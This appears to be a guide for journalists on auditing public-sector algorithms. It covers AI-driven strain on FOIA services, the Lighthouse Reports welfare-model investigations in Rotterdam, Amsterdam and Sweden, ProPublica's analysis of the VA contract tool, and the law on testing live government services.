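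The FOIA Advisory Committee reports that backlogs rose 27% across federal agencies in 2025. Staff losses are an obvious cause. The Education Department lost 54% of its FOIA staff, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs lost 39% each. The backlog at Veterans Affairs more than doubled, from 1,539 requests to 3,549. One official in the committee's survey said their agency now tells requesters in its acknowledgement letters to expect a twelve-month wait.

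In the same survey, 46% of the officials said they had received AI-generated requests, 4% said they had not, and 50% didn't know. Of those who had, 58% estimated that such requests made up 10% or less of the total they received, and another 26% estimated 11% to 25%.

Officials' judgments about which requests were AI-generated are impressions, and their reasons vary in quality. Some pointed to formal or oddly complex wording, others to poor formatting and almost-correct legal citations. Only one mentioned using detection software. Timing is better evidence of automation. One official reported a hundred requests within seconds, but the committee notes that ordinary scripts and letter generators, which people have used for years, can produce the same pattern. The committee recommended that agencies regularly assess whether they have enough staff and technology, but it did not recommend the ban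 on AI-generated requests that some officials wanted.

David Cuillier, a University of Florida researcher who served on the subcommittee that ran the survey, has a higher figure for one agency. He concluded that AI had at least partly written 29% or more of the July requests to the Education Department, up from almost none before 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The department also lost more than half its FOIA staff, so its delays alone don't show the effect of AI.

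British regulators are similarly unsure. *Freedom of Information in the news*, a data journalist's weekly round-up (Miller, 2026), reports a poll by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in which about 12% of people said they had made a request because an AI tool suggested it. The ICO director who presented the poll to MPs could not say definitively that AI was behind the steep rise in complaints to his office.

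### Agentic flooding

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on AI and public services. It defines agentic flooding as AI agents causing a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, substantially straining the service. The paper counts everyday chatbots as agents because most can now search the web, so someone who pastes a complaint written by a chatbot into an email can contribute to a flood.

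The researchers looked for cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and courts to freedom of information. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Models then collected and reviewed evidence on nearly all of them, and a person made the final decision on each. A case had to pass three tests:

1. AI could plausibly make the service cheaper to use, in some specific way.
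2. Official statements or another good source showed a matching change in demand.
3. A government source or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

Eighty-four cases in 11 countries met the criteria. Government officials attributed the case to AI in 58 of them, and the other 26 relied on outside sources alone. In 87% of the cases, people used language models to produce cheap, legally sophisticated text. In almost every case, people did the other steps by hand, such as finding and submitting the right form. The researchers found no evidence yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own. They add that such use would be hard to detect, because a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent fills it in.

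Schmitz and colleagues recorded longer or more complicated submissions in 90% of cases and more submissions in 60%. Half the cases showed both. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot show that AI caused the surges. They included only surges that someone had already blamed on AI, and they have volume figures for only 25 of the 84. Some of the rises they plot began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The dataset also does not show how common flooding is, because they did not measure what share of public services they had assessed.

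The study argues that any other explanation would need many officials and outlets, in different countries and services, to have made the same mistake independently. But the mistakes might not be independent. Officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and those in an office that has lost half its staff may prefer to blame requesters. The study makes a good case that AI-written text is reaching many public services, but it is much weaker evidence that AI explains the queues.

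Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, mostly with small measures. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools of their own, for instance to sort public comments, and in 13 they made minor changes to the service. In 14 they made access harder. Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a consultation by IP address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect barriers like these to stop most floods, because governments can introduce them quickly, but also to deter poorer and less digitally skilled people the most.

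### Cheaper to send, no cheaper to answer

AI makes a request easier to write, but an official still has to find the records, read them and black out what the law protects. If enough people send more requests, everyone, including the newsroom, waits longer.

Fifty requests from the newsroom would add very little to the load. Newsroom America reports that two data companies, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send roughly 180,000 requests a year to American public bodies, and that a third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. But some states have already responded by making requests easier to deny, and such rules may apply to audits as well as sales databases. A flat fee would also hurt a newsroom of five more than a company with millions in venture capital.

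Sending fewer, more specific requests therefore mostly helps the newsroom itself. It won't shorten the national queue, but it makes officials less likely to refuse the newsroom's requests or send them back for clarification.

Shared archives save work for both requesters and agencies. WhatDoTheyKnow and MuckRock publish many of the requests sent through them, with the replies, and an agent can search those before the newsroom sends a request of its own. Organisations can also share legal arguments. Civio has published its BOSCO case files, including the questions it put to a government security expert, on its page *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Another organisation facing the same security objection could start from those files.

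Public bodies could also publish more without waiting for a request. Miller suggested this on 4 December 2026 as a response to AI tools that tell people to make freedom of information requests when they can't find something online, though she found the government "less than enthusiastic" about transparency. If register entries for AI systems included variable lists, evaluations and outcome figures, the narrow letter above would need only one item. Public bodies cannot lawfully ignore the requests. Miller's round-up that week included one council that faced ICO enforcement over its backlog and another public body that was reprimanded for "suspending" a requester's rights.

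Agencies can also use AI to answer records requests. Marshall, who has litigated such requests for journalists for over a decade, considers AI low-risk for acknowledging letters and removing duplicate documents, but most dangerous for the decisions at the core of the law. He wants agencies to test whether each tool speeds up disclosure.

Almost all of this evidence concerns the burden on officials, not whether people who use AI get more records, which is what an auditor most needs to know. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026) reports that appeals to him rose from 593 to 1,084 in 2025–26, while requests rose only 13%. He named AI-supported appeals as one contributor to the rise. His decisions went wholly or partly in the requester's favour 77% of the time. He does not say how the AI-supported appeals fared, but the overall rate suggests that many refusals would be at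 least partly overturned on appeal.

A newsroom with an agent might therefore get more from appealing the refusals it receives than from sending more new requests. An appeal involves comparing the refusal with the statute and earlier decisions. An agent can do this much faster than a reporter, but someone has to check that every decision it cites exists. Appeals also have a queue, and the Commissioner has warned that he cannot provide adequate oversight without more money.

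## Examining a model, code or prompt that has been released

With a model file, reporters can change one fact about a person and see how that person's score changes. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, did this with the model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for investigation. It published the results with WIRED magazine in March 2023.

### How the files came

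Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) reports more than 100 records requests across a dozen countries, though the team gives the number of countries as eight in another account. Getting the material took nearly two years. The reporters contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam shared its code.

Rotterdam's first reply contained the source code, the list of variables, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for data scientists. The city refused to release the model file because fraudsters might use it to game the system. The reporters answered that people can hardly change most of the inputs, including age, the most influential one.

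Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes a year of formal appeals and informal talks. The city agreed at one point to create artificial data on which the reporters could train a similar model, and at another to let them run tests in its basement on a computer with no network connection. It backed out both times, and the reporters kept filing new requests to show that they would not give up. An independent committee heard their appeal in September 2022, and its chair asked whether the city could send her the model file as a PDF. Days later the city invited the reporters to a meeting and agreed to hand over the file. The team believes it would never have got the file without the informal talks.

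Rotterdam cited privacy and never agreed to release the training data. Instead, it sent a web page (an HTML file) with charts of each variable. A browser shows only the charts, but the page's code also contained the data behind them, with one row for each person. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed the mistake and asked for the data to be deleted. Lighthouse Reports consulted privacy experts and media lawyers, restricted access to the data and decided to keep it until publication.

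Few auditors can expect this much access. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that when the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, asked about a fraud-detection product, some agencies released contracts that listed validation tests among the deliverables. When the group requested the test results, agencies stonewalled or called them proprietary.

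### How the model produces a score

Rotterdam's model takes 315 inputs about a person and returns a score between 0 and 1. The inputs include age, sex, district and the length of the person's last relationship. Another 54 are caseworkers' judgements. For some of these, the software records any written comment as a 1 and a blank field as a 0, so praise and criticism have the same effect on the score.

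The model consists of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, up to nine in each of Rotterdam's trees, in which every answer determines the next question. The last answer leads to a number. A method called gradient boosting builds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier ones still make on the training data. To score a new person, the software takes them through all 500 trees, adds up the numbers and converts the total, *s*, to a value between 0 and 1. The usual conversion is:

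score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

With this formula, a total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 0.4 gives about 0.6.

Each question in a tree depends on the earlier answers, so no input adds a fixed amount to the total. After a question about sex, for example, the next might be about children for women and about Dutch language skills for men. Being male can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's. A reporter has to run the model on many people to learn how it scores women in general, because reading the trees won't show this.

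The model learned from data on 12,707 people the city had already investigated. About half had broken a rule, deliberately or by mistake, compared with about 21% of recipients the city investigated at random. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Age was still by far the most important input, and being young raised the score.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that find a violation, 100 investigations would uncover about 32 violations instead of 21. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the evaluation for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, but on these numbers two thirds of the investigations would still find nothing.

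Rotterdam ranked recipients by score and investigated people near the top. For its tests, Lighthouse treated the highest 10% of scores as high risk, as the city's own code did. That is 3,000 of the 30,000 recipients, but the city typically investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 a year, or 3% to 5%. Lighthouse notes that the city might not investigate the same person two years in a row, so people further down the list could also be investigated. Lighthouse's results describe the chance of scoring in the top 10%, which is higher than the chance of being investigated in any one year.

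### Testing the model with two copies of the data

The simplest fairness test compares how often the model flags two groups. Statistical parity holds when the rates are equal:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d = 1 means the model rates a person high risk, and G is the person's group, for example 1 for women and 0 for men. The formula holds when women and men are equally likely to be rated high risk. Since the cut-off is the top tenth, a group is over-represented if the model flags more than 10% of its members. If it flags 17%, the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.7.

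Unequal rates don't prove that sex itself affects the score. The women in the data might be younger, for instance, and the model might be reacting to their age. Controlled statistical parity therefore compares people who are alike in other respects:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

C stands for the other characteristics, and c for one set of their values. Real records are rarely enough to check this for a model with 315 inputs, because hardly any man and woman will match on all the other characteristics.

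Lighthouse solved that problem by using the model file to run a counterfactual test on thousands of people. It made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores was due only to the sex variable.

The reporters had to change some inputs together. For example, a person recorded as a parent must have at least one child. They found more than 130 such dependencies by studying the city's code and the data. For inputs such as days at the current address, they tried a few exact values instead of a range, because a range could fall on both sides of a tree's cut-off. Some of the resulting profiles were still improbable, such as a parent over 60 with a young child.

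The reporters compared real groups as well as altered copies, and the two methods sometimes gave quite different results:

| Characteristic | Real groups | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09, with one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |
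| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Parents score high mostly because of facts that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship, and only slightly because of parenthood itself. By contrast, other differences between the women and men in the data partly hide the effect of sex. Lighthouse put women's chance of a high-risk rating at 1.25 times men's.

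Language had a larger effect. When the reporters changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency from strong to poor, people became 2.22 times as likely to be rated high risk. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language indirect discrimination based on origin, so this was probably the most legally serious finding.

The reporters repeated the tests on artificial data that imitated the real records, in case the results came from testing the model on the same people it had learned from. Most results were similar. One exception was the comparison of men and women as groups, where men were slightly more likely to be flagged. In the altered copies, being a woman still raised the score.

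Lighthouse also changed several facts at once. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of the WIRED article, shows how such differences add up in a ranking where 30,000 is the riskiest place. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranks 16,815. These changes turn him into "Sara", an invented single mother:

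- Making him a woman adds 4,542 places.
- Two children add 2,134.
- The end of a long relationship adds 3,267.
- Trouble paying bills adds 1,959.

Sara ends up at 28,717, well inside the top tenth. Her rank is an estimate because the city didn't release everyone's scores. It gave Lighthouse only their average and spread, and the reporters generated 30,000 random scores with the same average and spread.

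### What the Rotterdam files could not show

Lighthouse could show whom the model flagged, but not whether its flags were correct more often for some groups than for others. To check that, Lighthouse needed the result of each past investigation, which the city refused to provide. Statistical parity does not account for how often each group breaks the rules. If parents did fail to report changes more often than other people, even an accurate model would flag a larger share of them.

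The missing results might not have settled the matter either. Some people were in the training data because of anonymous tips or checks on a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If investigators looked harder at one group, they would probably have found more violations there. Results from people chosen at random would have been much better evidence, but the reporters did not know who had been chosen that way.

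Lighthouse also lacked the records of the city's full welfare population. Scores in the training data tend to be higher than among recipients in general, so the size of each gap is uncertain, though the direction of the main results is more reliable. For example, when everyone in the data was recoded as a migrant mother, just over 26% scored above the cut-off. With an estimate of the real cut-off, which was lower, the figure was nearly 50%. The results apply to only one version of the model, from 2020 and 2021, because the city retrained it every year.

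Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had already stopped using the model in 2021. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) wrongly dates the end of the system to 2023, after the Lighthouse investigation.

They also argue that anyone who examined the model's categories alongside the history of Dutch welfare could have identified its biases before the city used it. The variable list was revealing, and the Rotterdam Court of Audit picked out fluency in Dutch as a possible source of discrimination. But the list doesn't show how much each variable affects the score. Whether a recipient was single had little effect, for instance, while the length of their current or last relationship had more. With the list but not the model file, reporters could write about what the city chose to count, but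 they would have to guess at the effect on a single mother.

### Amsterdam and Sweden

Amsterdam gave reporters much more help. In 2023 Lighthouse asked for files on Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation, and the city complied immediately. The model used 15 inputs, which did not include sex or nationality. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual results, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real records and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that the team knew of.

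For each group, the totals covered both correct and mistaken flags, which Lighthouse never had for Rotterdam. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the city's original model in 2025:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share flagged among people who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
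| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. Both a defender and a critic of the model could therefore cite true results: its flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged. When groups differ in how many people really need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

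Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly. It gave some training cases more weight than others, which removed much of the gap between nationalities. But when the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations without being noticeably better at selecting which applications to investigate.

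The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after nearly 1,600 applications and an estimated cost of €500,000, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It went back to caseworkers, though its own analysis had found that their decisions were also biased, against women and Dutch nationals.

Remote testing works only if the agency returns honest totals. Lighthouse saw no sign of tampering in Amsterdam, but the city could not reproduce some of its own earlier figures. In laboratory work by Goyal and colleagues, catching doctored answers depended on access, which suggests that remote testing would be much riskier with an agency that had something to hide.

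Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused nearly everything that Lighthouse Reports asked for. Over three years, the reporters sent dozens of requests and went to court twice, according to *Behind a veil of secrecy, the social security agency deploys discriminatory algorithms* (2024). As an experiment, they requested information that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency said it was confidential.

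The data came from another public body, the ISF, which supervises the agency. In 2018 the ISF had published a critical report on a model that selected parents for checks when they claimed benefits for looking after sick children. Lighthouse requested the data behind the report, and the ISF released the dataset that the agency had withheld. A newsroom facing a similar refusal could check whether an auditor or regulator has a copy.

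The dataset covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017 and recorded whether each had made a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random cases let Lighthouse Reports estimate how often each group made mistakes, which it could not do in Rotterdam. Lighthouse found that women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistake, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged.

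The result for people with a foreign background is more open to dispute. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were wrongly flagged 2.4 times as often as those with a Swedish background. But when the model flagged someone with a foreign background, it was 1.20 times as likely to be right. The finding for women is harder to dispute, because the model flagged them more often and its flags were slightly less reliable.

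The agency's own fairness test was very lenient. The model failed the first step for a group only if it doubled or halved that group's share of investigations, compared with random selection, or changed that share by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass.

Without the model or its list of inputs, the reporters could not explain what caused the differences. The data was also seven years old when they published in November 2024. The agency did not dispute their analysis, but argued that being selected was no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision.

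Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, citing the Lighthouse article in its *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). The welfare agency stopped using the model during the inquiry. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reported that the agency said it had stopped to check whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. IMY closed the case in November 2025 without deciding whether the model had been lawful, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025).

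### When the system is a prompt

An agency that uses a language model may not have a model file to release. Its system may consist of a prompt, code that supplies documents, and a model owned by a company such as OpenAI. This can make an audit easier, because outsiders can often pay to use the same model. If they also have the prompt, code and documents, and know the model's version and settings, they can run the system without the agency's help.

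The results may still not match exactly. Rotterdam's model always gives the same record the same score, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so auditors need to run each case more than once. Vendors also withdraw old models, and outsiders may then be unable to repeat the test.

In 2025 ProPublica examined a tool built to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. Its author was Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. He finished the first version on his second day there. A source gave ProPublica the code and the list of flagged contracts, and Lavingia had also published a version of the code.

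The tool used a language model first to extract details such as the contract's total value, and then to assess whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

Some of the faults were visible in the code and prompt. The code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, and omitted the rest of longer contracts. The prompt instructed the model to assess whether prices were reasonable but gave it no way to do so. It also used vague terms such as "core medical/benefits" without defining them, according to ProPublica.

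Other faults appeared only when ProPublica compared the results with the contracts. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct amounts were available in public databases. For a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, it filled in every field as "not found" and still recommended cancellation, on the assumption that the work was administrative.

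Rerunning the tool could show which faults mattered most. An auditor could give the same model the full contracts and count how many flags disappeared, then add proper definitions and count again. If most of the bad flags remained, that would support the experts who told ProPublica that the task was unsuitable for a general-purpose model. The auditor would first have to find the exact version used, because ProPublica says only that the models were older ones from OpenAI.

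A rerun still couldn't show how much the tool influenced the VA's decisions. Of the nearly 600 contracts the department cancelled, ProPublica found at least two dozen that the tool had flagged. The department said its staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling them, and officials had already been choosing contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived. The VA might have cancelled some of the two dozen without the tool.

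A benefits office's tool would be harder to rerun because the documents it processes would be claimants' files. Auditors would have to invent cases or ask claimants for permission to use their records.

### Which of these jobs an agent can do

People did the Rotterdam work before AI agents could do much of it. The evidence that agents could now do some of it comes mainly from METR's software tests. Those tests did not involve government systems, but their tasks were similar to rebuilding a released model.

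Rotterdam's model runs in R, a programming language for statistics. An agent can install the right software, load the model, create the altered copies and compare the scores. A newsroom could try this on the Rotterdam material first, since Lighthouse published its code and artificial data. If the agent reproduces Lighthouse's results, the newsroom has some reason to trust it with a new model. But the agent may be repeating the published numbers, so somebody should check its code as well. The website *Rotterdam Risk Scores* already lets visitors explore the model, and *The Mathematical Validation of AI* (2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, replicates and extends Lighthouse's investigation.

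An agent is also well suited to running the tests on all 315 variables. The main danger is a mistake that doesn't make the program fail. An agent that overlooked one of the 130 dependencies could score thousands of records that describe parents with no children, and return a table that looks valid but is meaningless. With hundreds of comparisons, some differences will also look significant by chance.

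Agents can translate and summarise manuals quickly, which would help a newsroom that requests files in several countries. But the released files may leave out important facts. Rotterdam's guide for caseworkers didn't mention that their notes went into the fraud model, and an agent might not point this out unless a reporter asked. The city's code included a bias check, but reporters learned only from officials that the city had never run it.

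An agent told to inspect every file would probably have found the training data hidden in the HTML page. But most agents run on an AI company's servers, so reporters who used one could be sending that company the records of thousands of welfare recipients. It would be safer to have the agent write and test its code on artificial data, and then run the code on the real records offline.

An AI agent could not have obtained the Rotterdam model. It could have drafted the requests and found academic papers to rebut the city's argument about gaming, but the city released the model only after a hearing and months of private negotiation. In the Veterans Affairs case, the files came from a source who trusted a reporter.

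Agents also can't settle which measure of fairness to use. An agent could calculate all four Amsterdam measures in seconds, but choosing among them means deciding which kind of unfairness matters most. Amsterdam wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly. A reporter might care more about the risk to applicants who have done nothing wrong, and should be prepared to defend that choice to the city and readers.

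Reporters must also do the interviews themselves. In Rotterdam, many people who had been investigated were afraid to talk. Three reporters spent weeks attending informal mothers' groups to gain their trust, according to the Pulitzer Center. Some recipients then used data protection law to request their own risk scores and the facts behind those scores, which helped show whether the model had selected them. The interviews also improved the technical work. The team couldn't test every combination of the model's 315 variables, so it used the interviews to decide which ones to try.

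## What the law allows before testing a live service

Reporters can test a released model on their own computers without asking anyone. Testing a live service means using the agency's computers, and sometimes entering false information, so laws against hacking and fraud may apply. Whether an auditor breaks those laws depends mostly on what they do and only a little on why. Most of the leading rulings concern companies' websites, and an agency's lawyers could argue that a benefits portal is different.

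### Reading public pages automatically

The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. It sometimes lets the computer's owner sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute by six votes to three in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States* (SCOTUSblog). Nathan Van Buren had used a government database for personal reasons, against a rule that limited it to work. The court held that he had not violated the statute, because he was allowed into the database. *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (Kerr, 2021) describes the test as whether a person got past a closed gate.

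Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that scraping public data is not access without authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Scraping a city's published contracts is therefore unlikely to be a federal crime. A separate part of the CFAA protects federal computers that are closed to the public, so an agent that reaches an internal page could create a more serious problem.

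Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 can apply even when a service has no password or other barrier. It is an offence to make a computer do something in order to reach data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person entitled to control it has not consented. An agency that publishes a page presumably consents to people reading it, but not necessarily to any amount of traffic. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that an organisation's implied consent to receive email did not extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. A newsroom has no such purpose, but the Act also covers recklessly impairing a computer, so an agent that sends ten thousand questions to a council's chatbot should send them slowly.

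A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access that breaches a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Reading an open page does not breach a security measure, although national laws can be stricter. Copying a whole database may infringe copyright or database rights. EU law lets research organisations copy material they can lawfully access for automated analysis, and lets newsrooms do the same unless the owner has reserved that right. The equivalent British exception covers only non-commercial research, but British public bodies publish much of their material under a licence that allows reuse.

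### Breaking terms of use

An agency website's terms of service might ban automated visits or false information. *Van Buren* did not settle whether ignoring such a ban can be a crime, because the court left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers can close the "gate" to a computer system or whether contracts and policies can too. Kerr thinks a test based on authentication, such as a password, is probably right. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says the law on terms of service is still uncertain but predicts that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly.

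The case closest to an outside audit is *Sandvig v. Barr*, which a trial court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, decided a year earlier, in 2020. Two computer scientists, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, then check whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked the candidates. The sites' terms prohibited false information, and the researchers argued that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech.

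Judge John Bates read the CFAA as covering people who bypass an "authentication gate", and held that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the law. He reasoned that terms are long, change often and give people too little warning of what could be a crime. Treating a breach as criminal would also turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". He added that courts should choose the narrower reading of an ambiguous criminal statute. Since the planned research was not a crime on that reading, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question.

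*Sandvig* did not give researchers a right to test websites, although some audit papers cite it as if it did. A trial court's opinion binds no other court, and the researchers' own lawyers call this one "just one judge's opinion" in the ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*. In 2018 the same court said the statute did prohibit the fictitious accounts. The 2020 opinion also says breaking a website's terms may have consequences under civil law.

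Prosecutors' policy probably protects auditors more in practice, because it applies across the country. The Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a charging policy last updated in May 2022, rules out charges based only on a breach of a public website's terms. Its examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites. But the policy gives defendants no enforceable rights, and the department can change it. It also treats a clear written demand to stop as withdrawing permission. *Sandvig* did not decide whether such a demand has that legal effect. A newsroom that receives one should pause the test and call a lawyer.

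Civil claims are a separate risk. hiQ won its appeal on the CFAA, but the trial court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. A city might find it harder than LinkedIn did to win such a case against a reporter, because the First Amendment limits how far public bodies can restrict speech and newsgathering. That argument is plausible, but a newsroom would be taking a risk if its test depended on it.

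In Britain, the question under the Computer Misuse Act is whether an agency's terms limit its consent to access. A banner reading "no automated access" would at least help to show that the auditor knew the access was unauthorised. The Act has no general public-interest defence, so the newsroom would have to rely on prosecutors choosing not to charge. The EU's position is clearer because, according to the recitals to the 2013 directive, a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. Website owners can still sue for breach of contract. In a 2015 case that Ryanair brought over scraping, the EU's Court of Justice held that they could restrict copying by contract even where no database right applied.

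### Creating an invented identity

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is unlikely to apply if a newsroom poses as a pensioner to question a city's benefits chatbot that is open to anyone, because it doesn't bypass any access restriction. The legal risk is higher if the service requires an account, and higher still if the account requires proof of identity.

*Sandvig* does not settle whether auditors may test a benefits portal with fictitious claimants. Wilson and Mislove planned to log in only with usernames and passwords they had created, on sites open to anyone who signed up. They also planned to state in each profile or job advert that the person or job was not real. Wilson had earlier used borrowed business information to get into CareerBuilder, but the court expressly declined to decide whether using false or borrowed business credentials would break the law. Benefits portals often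 require a national identity number, so testing one with a fictitious claimant is closer to using false or borrowed credentials than to the plan the court ruled on. Auditors also can't label the claimant as fictitious without spoiling the test.

Borrowing a real claimant's login to get around this is risky. Justice Department policy allows prosecutors to charge someone who is authorised to use only their own account and enters somebody else's. Even if the claimant agrees, the agency could argue that the claimant had no right to give permission.

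In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a false statement, intending to gain money or property or to cause someone else a loss or the risk of one. A false statement to a machine can count. A reporter who poses as a pensioner only to learn what a chatbot answers has a good defence, since the answer is not money or property. Forged identity documents fall under separate laws. The EU has no common rule on invented identities, so a test in several member states needs separate legal advice in each.

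The newsroom can often avoid making false statements by rewording its questions. For example, a tester can ask "What can a single parent with two children claim?" instead of falsely writing "I am a single parent with two children." This is safer but less realistic, because residents usually write about themselves. A chatbot may also answer the two versions differently.

### Submitting a false application

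Inventing an applicant to an agency is much riskier than inventing a social media user. The federal false-statements statute, *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, covers any matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. Anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in such a matter can go to prison for up to five years. The statute applies even if the service has no password or terms of use and the person is not trying to obtain money.

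A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision. False statements in a counterfactual test are almost always material, because the auditor invents facts that might change the decision, such as an applicant's income, to see whether they do.

The law on city and state benefits is less clear and depends partly on where the applicant lives. In the Herring case, a man who made a false statement on a Georgia unemployment application received a suspended one-year prison sentence and two years' probation, according to the Justice Department's brief. Georgia ran the programme, but the US Department of Labor supervised it and helped fund its administration. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 1990.

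The Ninth Circuit had taken the opposite view a year earlier, as Justice White noted in a dissent reproduced by FindLaw. It required a direct relationship between the lie and something a federal agency was authorised to do, and the Labor Department had no power over who received state unemployment benefits. Even there, the statute applies when a federal agency pays for the benefits themselves, according to a later Ninth Circuit opinion on FindLaw. The statute can also cover false statements to federally funded bodies outside government. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 913 Department or Agency* cites a case involving a non-profit subcontractor. States also have their own fraud laws, so a fictitious application could still be illegal where a federal court reads the statute narrowly.

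An auditor in Britain who submits a false claim to test how the Department for Work and Pensions decides claims may commit an offence, even if they withdraw it before payment. They could argue that withdrawing it shows no intention to gain or cause loss, which may work against a fraud charge. But social security law has a wider offence of making a statement the person knows to be false, either to obtain a benefit or for "any other purpose connected with" the legislation. Testing the department's decisions might well be such a purpose.

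EU law harmonises fraud offences mainly to protect the EU's own budget, so national law governs false welfare claims. Some national offences require an intention to obtain money, while others punish the false declaration itself. State auditors submit invented applications under official powers that reporters lack. A newsroom would usually do better to follow real people applying truthfully for themselves.

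### Storing personal data

A live test that uses invented people may still collect private information about real ones. A scraped decision might name a claimant, and a chat transcript might name an official. Volunteers' letters could reveal their health, debts or ethnic background.

The United States has no general federal data protection law that covers a newsroom. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal agencies, not reporters who receive their records. State privacy laws vary, and a university's ethics board may require consent even where the law doesn't. A volunteer's consent doesn't cover the other people mentioned in a letter.

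In the UK and EU, the newsroom is responsible for any personal data it decides to collect. It needs a lawful basis, a defined purpose and adequate security, plus additional justification for health and ethnicity data. Auditors may be exempt from some of these requirements.

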